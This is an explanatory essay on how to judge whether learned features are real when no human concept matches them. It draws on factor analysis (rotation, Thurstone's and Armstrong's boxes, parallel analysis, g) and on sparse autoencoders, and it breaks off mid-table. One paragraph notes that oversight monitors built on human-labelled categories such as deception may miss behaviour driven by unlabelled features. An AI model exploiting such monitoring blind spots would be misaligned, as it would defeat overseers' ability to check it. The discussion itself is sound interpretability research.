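# How to tell whether a learned feature is real when no human concept matches it

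## What a latent factor is and why it cannot be checked against a label

A latent factor is a quantity that researchers infer from patterns among measured variables and never observe directly. Psychologists infer general intelligence from the correlations among test scores. Financial economists infer common sources of risk from the way stock prices move together. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, extract similar quantities from the networks' internal activity and call them features. In all three fields, a statistical method produces columns of numbers, and researchers must then decide whether those numbers correspond to anything.

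Researchers usually interpret a factor by matching it to a concept they already have. A factor analyst looks at which measured variables have large weights on the factor and asks what they have in common. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (Tuazon, Abubo and Olea, 2026) gives the example of questionnaire items about anxiety, which lead the analyst to name the factor anxiety. Interpretability researchers do much the same. They collect the inputs on which a feature is most active and infer a concept from them, often with an automated pipeline, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Other methods need the concept first. For instance, a probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's internal activity, so it needs examples that someone has already labelled.

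We cannot check a feature against a label when people have no concept that matches it. A feature in a protein model may lack a label because it is noise or because the model has picked up a regularity that no biologist has noticed, and we cannot tell which from the failed match. A successful match is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity correlated reasonably well with human judgements of sentiment. They suggest writing its concept as "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", because it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that the ordinary word would hide.

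### The factor model and rotation

Factor analysts met the underlying difficulty long before anyone trained a large neural network. Suppose a researcher gives several tests to many people and writes each person's scores, measured from the average, as a vector x. The common factor model is

x = Λf + ε

Here f is a short list of factors, fewer than there are tests. Λ is the table of loadings, the weights that link each test to each factor. The last term, ε, holds whatever is left over in each test, including measurement error. In the simplest version the factors are uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1, they are independent of ε, and the leftover parts of different tests are uncorrelated, so that their covariance matrix Ψ has entries only on its diagonal. It follows that the covariance matrix of the test scores is

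Cov(x) = ΛΛ' + Ψ

where the prime marks a transposed matrix. All the correlation between different tests comes from ΛΛ'.

Any rotation matrix R satisfies RR' = I. If we replace the loadings Λ with ΛR and the factors f with R'f, their product is ΛRR'f = Λf, so the new factors account for every score exactly as the old ones did. The new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1, because R'IR = I. The covariance matrix is also unchanged, because ΛRR'Λ' + Ψ = ΛΛ' + Ψ.

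Four tests are enough to see what this does to interpretation. Let two verbal tests load 0.8 on one factor and 0 on the other, let two spatial tests do the reverse, and rotate by 45 degrees. Since 0.8 × 0.707 is about 0.57, the loadings become:

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
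| Block design | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Map reading | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

An analyst who saw the first pair of columns would report a verbal ability and a spatial ability. One who saw the second pair would report a general ability, on which all four tests load equally, and a contrast between verbal and spatial people. Both solutions imply a correlation of 0.64 between the two verbal tests, calculated as 0.8 × 0.8 in the first and 0.32 + 0.32 in the second. Both also imply a correlation of zero between vocabulary and map reading (0.32 − 0.32 in the second solution) and leave 0.36 of each test's variance unexplained. Testing more people would not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the covariance matrix, and both solutions imply the same matrix. Rotating the factors by any other angle would fit equally well, and letting them correlate with each other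 would allow still more solutions that fit equally well.

Analysts therefore choose a rotation on other grounds, often because the result makes sense to them. Tuazon and colleagues mention a textbook name for this standard, the "WOW criterion". Their own method explicitly uses human meaning. Among rotations that fit equally well, it selects the one in which similarly worded questionnaire items get similar loadings. This makes sensible use of what people know about questionnaires, but it has no obvious counterpart when the measured variables are a chess engine's internal activations, which have no wording.

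The shape of the data can fix the rotation without any appeal to meaning. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) starts from a classical 1956 result that all rotations fit equally well if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. The scatter of two independent Gaussian factors is a round cloud with no preferred axes. By a theorem that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables with this property. So if the factors are independent but not Gaussian, the scatter has corners or streaks that can reveal the axes.

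Sparse factors, which are zero for most people and large for a few, help show where the axes belong. Suppose nine people in ten had a value of exactly zero on the verbal factor, and likewise on the spatial one. Almost everyone with a non-zero value would then lie along one axis or the other, forming two streaks on a plot. Axes turned by 45 degrees would miss both. Rohe and Zeng measure sparsity with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis equals 3 for a Gaussian and is larger for heavy-tailed distributions. They prove that it exceeds 3 for any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time. Varimax, the most popular rotation method, turns the axes towards such streaks. In a collection of 300,000 New York Times articles, it aligned the axes with the streaks. The psychologist Louis Thurstone looked for the same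 streaks in the 1940s but had no proof that they meant anything.

The information that identifies the rotation shrinks to nothing as the factors approach a normal distribution. According to *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), the sample size sufficient to recover the rotation grows roughly with the inverse square of the kurtosis's excess over 3, so halving the excess calls for about four times the data. The guarantee also assumes that the factors are independent, so it does not hold if, for example, verbal and spatial ability are correlated.

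### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool behind most of the unnamed features in current AI models, rests on the same bet on sparsity. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small second network that rebuilds the list from a few active features at a time. If h is the vector of activations, the encoder computes

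z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

and the decoder rebuilds the activations as

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z say how active each feature is. The function σ sets many of them to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. W_dec plays the part of the loadings Λ, and z the part of the factors f. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, weighted by λ, and penalises using many features at once. Researchers usually hold the columns of W_dec at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink every entry of z and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making z sparser. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

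Unlike a factor model, an SAE normally has more features than there are measured variables. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activations at the layer they studied are lists of 768 numbers. Their SAEs had 4,096 features, with 40 allowed to be active at a time.

The sparsity penalty removes the free rotation of the factor model, at least in easy cases. Suppose two features are at right angles, and negative activity is allowed for simplicity. An input that contains only the first feature has the code (1, 0), with a penalty of 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71), which produces the same reconstruction but raises the penalty to 1.41, so the penalty favours the original code. If the two features always occur together, the original code is (1, 1), with a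 penalty of 2, and the rotated code is (1.41, 0), with a penalty of 1.41. The penalty then favours the rotated code, and the SAE learns one merged feature instead of two. More generally, the rotated code has the lower average penalty when both features occur in more than about 41 per cent of the inputs that contain either. The penalty therefore selects a solution, but whether it is the right one depends on how the features are distributed in the data.

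Much recent theory concerns when an SAE finds the right features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features when they are so sparse that nearly every input contains only one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) limits how many features a data point may contain, and warns that isolating them becomes much harder, or even impossible, when its conditions fail. Nelson and colleagues require only that two SAEs trained independently on the same data arrive at nearly the same features and codes, apart from order and sign. They identify four conditions for this agreement. Reconstruction must be accurate, the data must cover the space of activations densely enough, features that occur together must point in sufficiently different directions, and features must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The merged pair violates the last condition.

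Even a perfectly stable set of feature directions may not determine which features are present. If three feature directions lie in one plane, and two can be active at a time with negative activity allowed, then any two of them can exactly rebuild any point in the plane. The same activations therefore have three equally good codes, each with a different set of features present. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. Barez and colleagues think strongly overlapping directions are probably unavoidable in large language models, and they advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features that fail to reappear from one training run to the next can still span a shared subspace that does, so the old rotation problem may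 persist in the new method.

### Three questions about whether a feature is real

"Is this feature real?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

**Is the pattern more than noise?** A method that searches for structure will usually find some in any data, so the feature may be an artefact. The researcher wants to know whether it would appear again with a different sample, starting point or reasonable method.

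A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct the activations of the model under study, so it may learn features that are real patterns in those activations but that the model's computation does not depend on. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) cites experiments with formal languages in which SAE features correlated with recognisable properties of the input but had little causal effect on the model's computation.

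**Is it real in the world?** A model can rely heavily on a feature that tracks nothing of interest. For example, a diagnostic model might have a feature that responds to the make of the scanner, because one hospital used that scanner for its sickest patients. The feature could recur in every training run, and deleting it could change the diagnoses, even though it tracks the scanner rather than the disease. Anyone who claims that a feature is real in the world therefore has to specify what it tracks.

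Factor analysts who study test scores or stock returns have no network to inspect, so the question about the model doesn't arise for them in this form. Once they have shown that a factor is more than noise, their next step is to argue from outside evidence that it is real in the world.

For neural networks, the question about the model has the most developed answer, but that answer depends on being able to name the feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activity represents some property Z. The activity must carry information about Z. The model must use that information, so that removing it damages performance. And it must be possible to make the model misrepresent Z, meaning that transplanting the activity from an input that has Z into one that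 lacks it should make the model more likely to treat the second input as having Z. The first and third criteria can't be tested without knowing which inputs have Z. The checks that Barez and colleagues recommend for SAE features have the same problem, since they test whether deleting or activating a feature removes or produces "the corresponding concept". Without a name, researchers can still change the feature and measure what happens to the output, which can show that the model depends on the feature but not what the feature represents.

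### Three senses of "no human concept"

In 2022 Been Kim drew human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, a diagram that Hewitt and colleagues reproduce. Circle H contains the concepts people have, and circle M contains the concepts a machine has. Sentiment and refusal lie roughly in the overlap. Some human concepts lie outside M, and the part of M outside H contains the distinctions the machine makes but people don't.

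Definitions of a machine concept vary. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines it as any property whose value is determined by some function of the machine, so "neuron 1383 fires" is a concept. On this account, a person understands a concept to the extent that they can predict its value on new examples. Barez and colleagues define a concept more strictly, as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, and they say outright that it need not have a natural human description. The stricter definition is more useful here because under the looser one M is full of trivial concepts, and knowing that a concept lies outside H tells us almost nothing.

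Even so, the region of M outside H mixes together at least three kinds of case.

In the mildest kind of novelty, people know the ingredients but have not combined them in this way or used them for this purpose. People easily understand this kind of novelty. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a centaur, which people can understand without ever having met one.

Some patterns have no name even though people could describe them. *Xeno-Interpretability* gives a hypothetical example of an intervention that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to both contain the letter a. No language has a word for this pattern because nobody has needed one, but people can describe it in one line and anyone can check it. Hewitt and colleagues have such cases in mind when they propose inventing new words for machine concepts.

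The third case is a pattern that people may be unable to describe at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these patterns alien concepts, and draw them as a smaller region inside the part of M outside H. An alien concept has a causal role in the model's computation, but people effectively cannot translate it into human terms, however much effort or explanation they use. Pierucci and colleagues use "xeno-representation" for distinctions a model makes that have no adequate human counterpart.

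We often can't tell which kind we are looking at. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move and went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues place the idea behind that move outside H, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet understood it. It could be an old principle in a new setting, a describable pattern without a name, or something stranger. A good description would show that the idea is not alien, but failed attempts, however many, would show only that nobody has described it yet.

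Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that general AI systems built on neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They acknowledge that they offer no argument for this. They say interpretability needs some version of the conjecture to be true, since researchers could hardly explain a model whose main concepts they couldn't understand, but this is a reason to hope for the conjecture rather than evidence for it.

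The features that researchers have found so far do look familiar, but Pierucci and colleagues argue that most search methods begin with a human label, and even those that do not are commonly judged by whether people can label the results. Such methods would find familiar concepts whatever else the model contained. This seems right, and it greatly weakens any argument based on how familiar the known features look. Their more formal argument is less convincing. They observe that if activations are treated as continuous, there are more ways to sort a model's internal states into two groups than there are finite descriptions. A real computer has finitely many states, so every grouping has a description in principle, though perhaps an impossibly long one. Most of these groupings are arbitrary anyway, and they accept that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any that people cannot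 describe.

They also grant that a language model should have much in common with its human readers, since it learns from what people have written. There is much less reason to expect this of a model trained on DNA or on games against itself.

The stakes differ between science and oversight. If a model of proteins or disease has learned a regularity that nobody knows, the discovery would be among the features without labels, and a rule that discards whatever people cannot name would lose it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that interpretability can turn this machine knowledge into human knowledge, and fear a world that depends on knowledge no person has. A scientist who mistakes noise for a discovery may waste some months in the laboratory.

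People who oversee AI systems have to worry more about the opposite mistake, dismissing a real feature as noise because it has no label. They monitor for categories that people can specify in advance, such as deception or power-seeking, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour might depend on a distinction that none of these categories captures. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems become superhuman. If they are right, overseers who ignore every unlabelled feature will miss more of what drives a system just as it becomes harder to check in other ways.

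## Factor analysis of objects whose true dimensions were known

Researchers can check whether factor analysis finds real factors by trying it on objects whose dimensions they already know, such as boxes. They can calculate many other quantities from a box's length, width and height, including areas, diagonals and volume. Given only the correlations among these quantities, factor analysis should return three factors that match the three dimensions.

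### Thurstone's boxes

Louis Thurstone published two versions of this test. In 1940 he made up 20 boxes and calculated 20 quantities for each. R Documentation's *ThurstoneBox20*, part of the manual for a statistics package, lists the quantities, which include squares, logarithms, areas and diagonals, but not length, width or height themselves. For his 1947 textbook he used 30 boxes and 26 quantities. Later writers often call these boxes hypothetical too, but R Documentation's *ThurstoneBox26* (2024) quotes Thurstone saying that his laboratory measured them.

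Many of Thurstone's quantities were products or ratios, which the factor model could fit only approximately because it adds factors together. Most of them also mixed two dimensions. To separate the dimensions, Thurstone looked for what he called simple structure, a rotation in which nearly every quantity has a loading of about zero on at least one factor. For example, the area of a box's front depends on height and length, so its loading on the width factor should be about zero. He rotated the factors by hand until such zeros appeared, and the three resulting factors matched length, width and height.

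A computer rotation in Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, came very close to Thurstone's. These are some of its loadings:

| Quantity | Height factor | Length factor | Width factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.99 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Length | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Width | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Height × length | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.01 |
| Length × width | −0.02 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
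| Height ÷ length | 0.75 | −0.83 | 0.01 |
| Height × length × width | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Thurstone already knew what he was looking for when he achieved this apparent success. Browne asked whether automatic methods could find the same solution without that knowledge. Each method scores rotations for simplicity and searches for the one with the best score. A search can get stuck at a solution that is better only than similar ones, so Browne ran each method from 100 random starting points.

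Varimax and direct quartimin, its counterpart for correlated factors, each reached a single, wrong solution from all 100 starting points. Both favour solutions in which each variable loads on one factor, but only three of the 26 quantities depend on a single dimension. Less familiar methods stopped at several solutions, one of which was right. They reached the right one from 12 to 56 per cent of the starting points, depending on the method, and it usually didn't have the best score. Browne concluded that nobody could have picked it out without knowing how Thurstone had made the data.

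On these data, the methods that gave the same result from every random start were always wrong, which weakens the case for treating agreement between starts as evidence that a factor is real.

### Armstrong's metal boxes

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, imagined a researcher named Tom Swift who had no idea what he was looking for. Swift works for a metals company that has received 63 solid metal boxes. Armstrong generated the data himself, with seven boxes for each of nine metals, including aluminium, lead and gold. He drew thickness and width at random from the whole numbers 1 to 4, and length from 1 to 6, ensuring that no box was thicker than it was wide or wider than it was long.

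Swift's staff take 11 accurate measurements of each box. Five are thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six are volume, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length and internal diagonal, which can all be calculated from the first five with simple formulas.

Swift then follows a standard procedure. He runs a principal components analysis, which finds weighted sums of the measurements that account for as much of their variance as possible. Each component has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for when every measurement has a variance of 1. Swift keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1, since the others account for less than a single measurement does. He rotates the components he has kept, requires them to stay uncorrelated, and interprets only loadings larger than 0.70. He gets three components, which together account for 90.7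 per cent of the variance:

| Swift's name | Measurements with large loadings |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, total edge length |
| Intensity | Density, cost per pound |
| Shortness | Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area |

By the usual signs, the analysis has gone well. Every measurement has a large loading on exactly one component, and Swift can name every component, though he has trouble with the one he calls compactness. But he has found only three dimensions, and Armstrong built in five. Swift plans to use his three to work out what determines the total cost of a box, although the true formula is weight times cost per pound, both of which he measured at the start.

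His results could also mislead him about boxes he hasn't seen. Surface area and volume correlate at 0.969 in this shipment, so he might conclude that they measure the same thing. Armstrong points out that a very thin box can have the surface area of a cube and much less volume. For instance, a cube with sides of 2 has a surface area of 24 and a volume of 8, while a square sheet 0.1 thick with the same surface area has a volume of about 1.1.

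When Swift keeps four components instead of three, they resemble thickness, width, length and intensity. These are much closer to the true dimensions, but Armstrong notes that the result looks better only to people who already know them. Adding nine more measurements, such as hardness, melting point and reflectivity, makes the result worse. Swift finds five components and, with much difficulty, names them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

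Armstrong had real studies in mind, such as Raymond Cattell's 1949 analysis of 69 national cultures, whose 12 factors included "bourgeois philistinism". Armstrong thought researchers should write down before the analysis how many factors they expected and of what kind, because otherwise they had nothing to judge the results against. This is sensible advice for someone with a theory, but it doesn't help with a feature that nobody anticipated.

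### The reply

In *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) raised six objections and argued that Swift's choices were at fault, not factor analysis.

Swift used principal components, which don't separate the variance that measurements share from the variance peculiar to each one. The factor model does this with its term ε. He relied on the eigenvalue rule to decide how many components to keep, and he forced the components to be uncorrelated. His cutoff of 0.70 hid large loadings. When Preacher and MacCallum repeated his analysis on similar data, total edge length loaded 0.76 on one component and 0.65 on another, and the cutoff would have hidden the second loading. Cost per pound was the only measurement of its supposed factor, and a factor analysis can't identify a common factor from one variable. Several measurements were also products of the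 dimensions, which the factor model can't represent exactly.

Swift's rotation required uncorrelated factors, which clearly harmed the analysis because it couldn't reproduce the correlations among the boxes' true dimensions. A box in this shipment can't be wider than it is long or thicker than it is wide, so thick boxes tend to be wide and long. Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes by Armstrong's rules and found correlations of 0.60 between thickness and width, 0.37 between width and length, and 0.22 between thickness and length.

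Armstrong's original data no longer existed, so the reanalysis used a correlation matrix that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker had built in the same way. It used a proper factor model, with two other methods for choosing the number of factors, and allowed the factors to correlate. This time the analysis produced four factors. Thickness, width and length each loaded above 1 on a separate factor, which is possible when factors correlate. Density and cost per pound both loaded on the fourth, at 1.00 and 0.75.

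The repaired method recovered the three dimensions of the boxes, but it still found four factors where Armstrong had built in five. Preacher and MacCallum reply that the correlations never contained five. The five properties exist, but density and cost didn't vary separately enough in this shipment to appear as two factors. The denser metals tended to cost more, with gold the extreme case, and one measurement of cost and two that depend on density gave the analysis little to distinguish them by.

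This seems right, and it limits what a factor can tell us. Factor analysis finds how the objects in a sample vary, which need not be the properties each object has. Wilson and Worcester (1939), in *Note on Factor Analysis*, had made the same point with imaginary bricks. They showed that the results of a principal components analysis depend on the population studied, and remarked that whether the dimensions of bricks are correlated depends on how the bricks were made.

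The repair is weaker evidence than it seems that the method works when the true dimensions are unknown. Preacher and MacCallum already knew the true dimensions, and they chose four factors over five partly because the four were easier to interpret. They also applied their approach to 24 ability tests taken by 145 schoolchildren. It gave a cleaner pattern than Swift's procedure, but the pattern can't be checked because nobody knows the true abilities.

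Starting with a theory does not remove the danger either. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the factors beforehand and tests how well they fit the data. Greene, Watts and colleagues (2021) warn in *Misbegotten methodologies and forgotten lessons from Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine* that the strict assumptions of such models can hide complexity in data on mental disorders.

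### Parallel analysis

The rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 comes from a 1954 proof by Louis Guttman. He showed that if the factor model holds exactly in a whole population, there are at least as many factors as eigenvalues above 1. Swift, like many real researchers, treated this minimum as the actual number and applied it to a sample.

Samples cause trouble for the rule because chance alone produces eigenvalues above 1. Two unrelated tests will rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a sample. If the correlation is 0.1, the two eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.9, and the first counts as a factor under the rule. The same happens for nearly every pair of unrelated tests.

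Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed comparing the real data with noise instead. The method, which later writers named parallel analysis, works like this:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and list them from largest to smallest.
2. Generate random, unrelated data with the same number of people and variables.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the random data and list them in the same order.
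4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and average the largest eigenvalues, the second largest, and so on. Many analysts now use the 95th percentile instead of the average, which is stricter.
5. Going down the list, keep factors until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed its random counterpart.

Here is a made-up example with six tests and 100 people:

| Position | Observed eigenvalue | Average simulated eigenvalue | Above 1? | Above noise? |
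|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.34 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.19 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.06 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.94 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.81 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.66 | No | No |

The old rule keeps three factors and parallel analysis keeps two, because random data would also produce a third eigenvalue of about 1.06. The gap can be much larger with more variables. According to a commentary in Psychometrika, Horn's own example had 297 people and 65 ability measures. The old rule gave 16 factors and parallel analysis gave 9. McArdle (2016) quotes the psychologist Bill Revelle as saying that no rule for the number of factors is best, but the old rule is the worst.

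The old rule can also keep too few factors, as it did with the metal boxes. Preacher and MacCallum used a version of parallel analysis that first replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimates of the variance each measurement shares with the others. This lowers the simulated eigenvalues too, so a factor can be kept even if its eigenvalue is well below 1. With this change, the first five eigenvalues of Tucker's matrix were 6.85, 1.65, 1.08, 0.52 and 0.09. The fourth was larger than the matching eigenvalue from random data, but the fifth was not.

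Parallel analysis doesn't depend on what a factor means, so it works just as well on factors without names. Finance researchers use a formula for the range of eigenvalues that noise produces, and interpretability researchers compare trained networks with random ones, for much the same reason. But the comparison is only with data that have no structure. A factor that passes is probably more than sampling noise, but it may still be an artefact of the measurement method.

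### Difficulty factors

Difficulty factors are an artefact of this kind. They arise when test items are scored pass or fail and some are much easier than others. George Ferguson drew attention to the problem in 1941.

Suppose 100 people differ in one ability and nothing else, and take a test of four items. Everyone above a certain level of ability passes an item and everyone below it fails. The 90 ablest people pass item A, 80 pass B, 20 pass C and only 10 pass D. Every item measures the same ability without error, yet the correlations are:

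| | A (90 pass) | B (80 pass) | C (20 pass) | D (10 pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |

Two pass/fail items can correlate perfectly only if the same people pass both. A and D can't come close to a perfect correlation, because 80 people pass A and fail D. Items of similar difficulty therefore correlate more strongly than items of different difficulty, even though all four items measure the same thing.

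The eigenvalues of this matrix are 2.02, 1.32, 0.34 and 0.31, so the old rule keeps two components. After a varimax rotation, the easy items load about 0.9 on one component and less than 0.15 on the other, and the hard items do the reverse. An analyst could easily name the components "basic reasoning" and "advanced reasoning".

Parallel analysis doesn't help. In a sample of 1,000 people with the same pass rates, noise would push the largest of four eigenvalues only slightly above 1, so a second eigenvalue of 1.32 would pass easily. Repeating the study with new people would give the same two components, even though there is only one ability.

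Roderick McDonald and K. S. Ahlawat argued in 1974 that the extra factor is caused by curvature, not difficulty as such. The factor model assumes that the chance of passing an item rises in a straight line with ability. In the example, the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at a different point for each item, and a linear model needs an extra factor to fit those jumps. If the lines were straight, differences in difficulty alone would produce no extra factor.

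Something similar may have happened with the metal boxes. When Preacher and MacCallum tried a fifth factor, it had modest loadings on volume, weight, surface area and cross-sectional area, all of which involve multiplying dimensions.

Analysts who suspect a difficulty factor can estimate tetrachoric correlations, which are the correlations between the continuous abilities assumed to lie behind the pass/fail answers. In the example these would all be 1, leaving a single factor. But this works because the analyst knows which items are easy and that differences in difficulty can produce an extra factor. With a kind of measurement nobody has studied, the equivalent distortion might go unrecognised.

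### What success on known cases allows researchers to conclude

A test on known cases assesses the method, so it is useful even when no one can name the factors the method later finds in new data. But the result carries over only if the new data are similar enough to the known cases, which is hard to judge.

Browne's work on the boxes shows how easily this can go wrong. After the standard rotations had failed, he tried a weighting scheme designed by Edward Cureton and Stanley Mulaik that gives less influence to variables it estimates to be mixtures of several factors. Every rotation method he combined with it recovered Thurstone's dimensions. The scheme also gave good results on the 24 ability tests and some other classic data sets, and for a while he thought he had solved the rotation problem for good.

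Then he built an example on which the scheme failed. Ten variables each depended strongly on one of three uncorrelated factors, and two more depended very weakly on two factors each. Ordinary varimax recovered the loadings to three decimal places. But the scheme gave the ten clear variables a weight of zero, so the two weak ones determined the rotation. Four variables that should have loaded 0.90 on one factor and zero on the others instead loaded 0.52 on all three. The scheme had solved the harder box problem by relying on a property of the boxes that this simpler data lacked.

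Success on known cases therefore supports only the conclusion that the method recovers factors from data like these. The proofs about sparse autoencoders are limited in the same way, because they assume that features are sparse enough and don't show that this holds for a chess or protein model.

Researchers can make the known cases more like real data. Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969) thought that data generated directly from the factor model were too clean. In *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices*, they developed a way to simulate correlation matrices that resembled real ones more closely, and tried three methods of extracting factors on 54 of them. Varying the known cases shows where a method starts to fail, but only for the complications that the researcher thought to include.

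A researcher who tries several rotations on the boxes and reports the one that gives length, width and height has used the known answer to choose the method. Researchers can't do this with unnamed features, because they have no known answer to consult. In a fairer test, the researcher fixes the whole procedure, including how many factors to keep and which of several solutions to prefer, before comparing the result with the truth.

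Swift's failure is evidence against one common combination of choices in factor analysis, not against the whole method. Armstrong took it as a warning against deriving theory from factor analysis at all, but better choices recovered most of the structure he had built in. The problem was still serious, because Preacher and MacCallum could list many recent articles in respected journals that used all or part of that combination.

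The methods may also influence which data researchers collect. Browne cites Yates's suggestion that psychologists tend to pick variables that each reflect one factor because the available rotation methods work well only on those. The standard methods do work well on the 24 ability tests, where about two thirds of the variables each reflect one factor. Psychologists can write new test items until the data suit the method, but researchers who study a trained network have to work with the activations it produces.

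## General intelligence as one pattern of correlations with several possible causes

Thurstone could compare his factors with the boxes, but intelligence researchers have only test scores and whatever else they know about the people tested. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject or mental test tended to do well in the others. Even the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated with success in classics, though less strongly. Psychologists have since found positive correlations among nearly all mental tests, in many populations, and call this pattern the positive manifold.

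Spearman inferred that every test draws on one general ability, g, and on a second ability specific to that test. In the factor model, with all scores scaled to a variance of 1, this means

X_i = λ_i g + ε_i

so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. With four tests the model also makes a prediction that can fail. The products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ must all be equal, because each contains the same four loadings. Spearman used this check to look for a general factor. Modern test batteries usually need extra factors for verbal, spatial and other abilities, and g is then whatever those factors share. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

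Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues distinguish two meanings of g in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). Psychometric g is the factor found by analysing test scores, and few people doubt that the analysis produces it. Psychological g is some real quantity in people, such as mental speed or brain efficiency, that causes the scores to correlate. The dispute is about whether psychometric g is good evidence for psychological g.

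### The case for a general factor

If g were a by-product of the particular tests in a battery, different batteries should give different g factors. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues checked this in 2004 with 436 adults who had each taken three batteries. The three g factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with five batteries and a very different sample, 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and a somewhat narrow range of ability. The batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The correlations between g factors were all at least 0.95, except for those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. That test consists of four very similar kinds of matrix puzzle. Ordinary total scores from the same batteries would agree less well, because the correlations between factors already have measurement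 error removed.

The g factors from different sets of tests agree less when the tests differ more in purpose. Kaufman (2012) compared the g of cognitive tests with the g of school achievement tests, in samples that included 4,969 people who took the Woodcock-Johnson batteries. The average correlation was 0.83, so the two were closely related but not identical.

Researchers now rely on this consistency in other work. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* extracted g from ten tests in one group of people, five in another and thirteen in a third, and treated g as the same quantity in all three groups.

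Psychometric g also predicts outcomes outside the tests, including school achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life, so it is more than sampling noise or an artifact of one publisher's tests. But this doesn't show that g is a single cause, because a summary of several different things can also predict outcomes. For example, an index of social position built from income, education and neighbourhood may predict health without being a single thing that acts on the body.

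### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. In his later version, the mind contains many small, independent elements he called bonds, which could be inherited traits, bits of knowledge or habits of thought. Each test draws on a random sample of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the bonds in that sample. Two tests correlate because their samples share some bonds.

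Suppose there are 10,000 uncorrelated elements, each with a variance of 1. Test A draws on a random 81 per cent of them and test B on an independently chosen 64 per cent. Each score is the sum of its elements, so its variance equals the number of elements in it, and the covariance of the two scores equals the number they share. A and B should share 0.81 × 0.64 × 10,000 elements, or 5,184. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 90 and 80, gives a correlation of 0.72.

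| Tests | Expected shared elements | Product of standard deviations | Expected correlation | One factor with loadings 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5,184 | 90 × 80 = 7,200 | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
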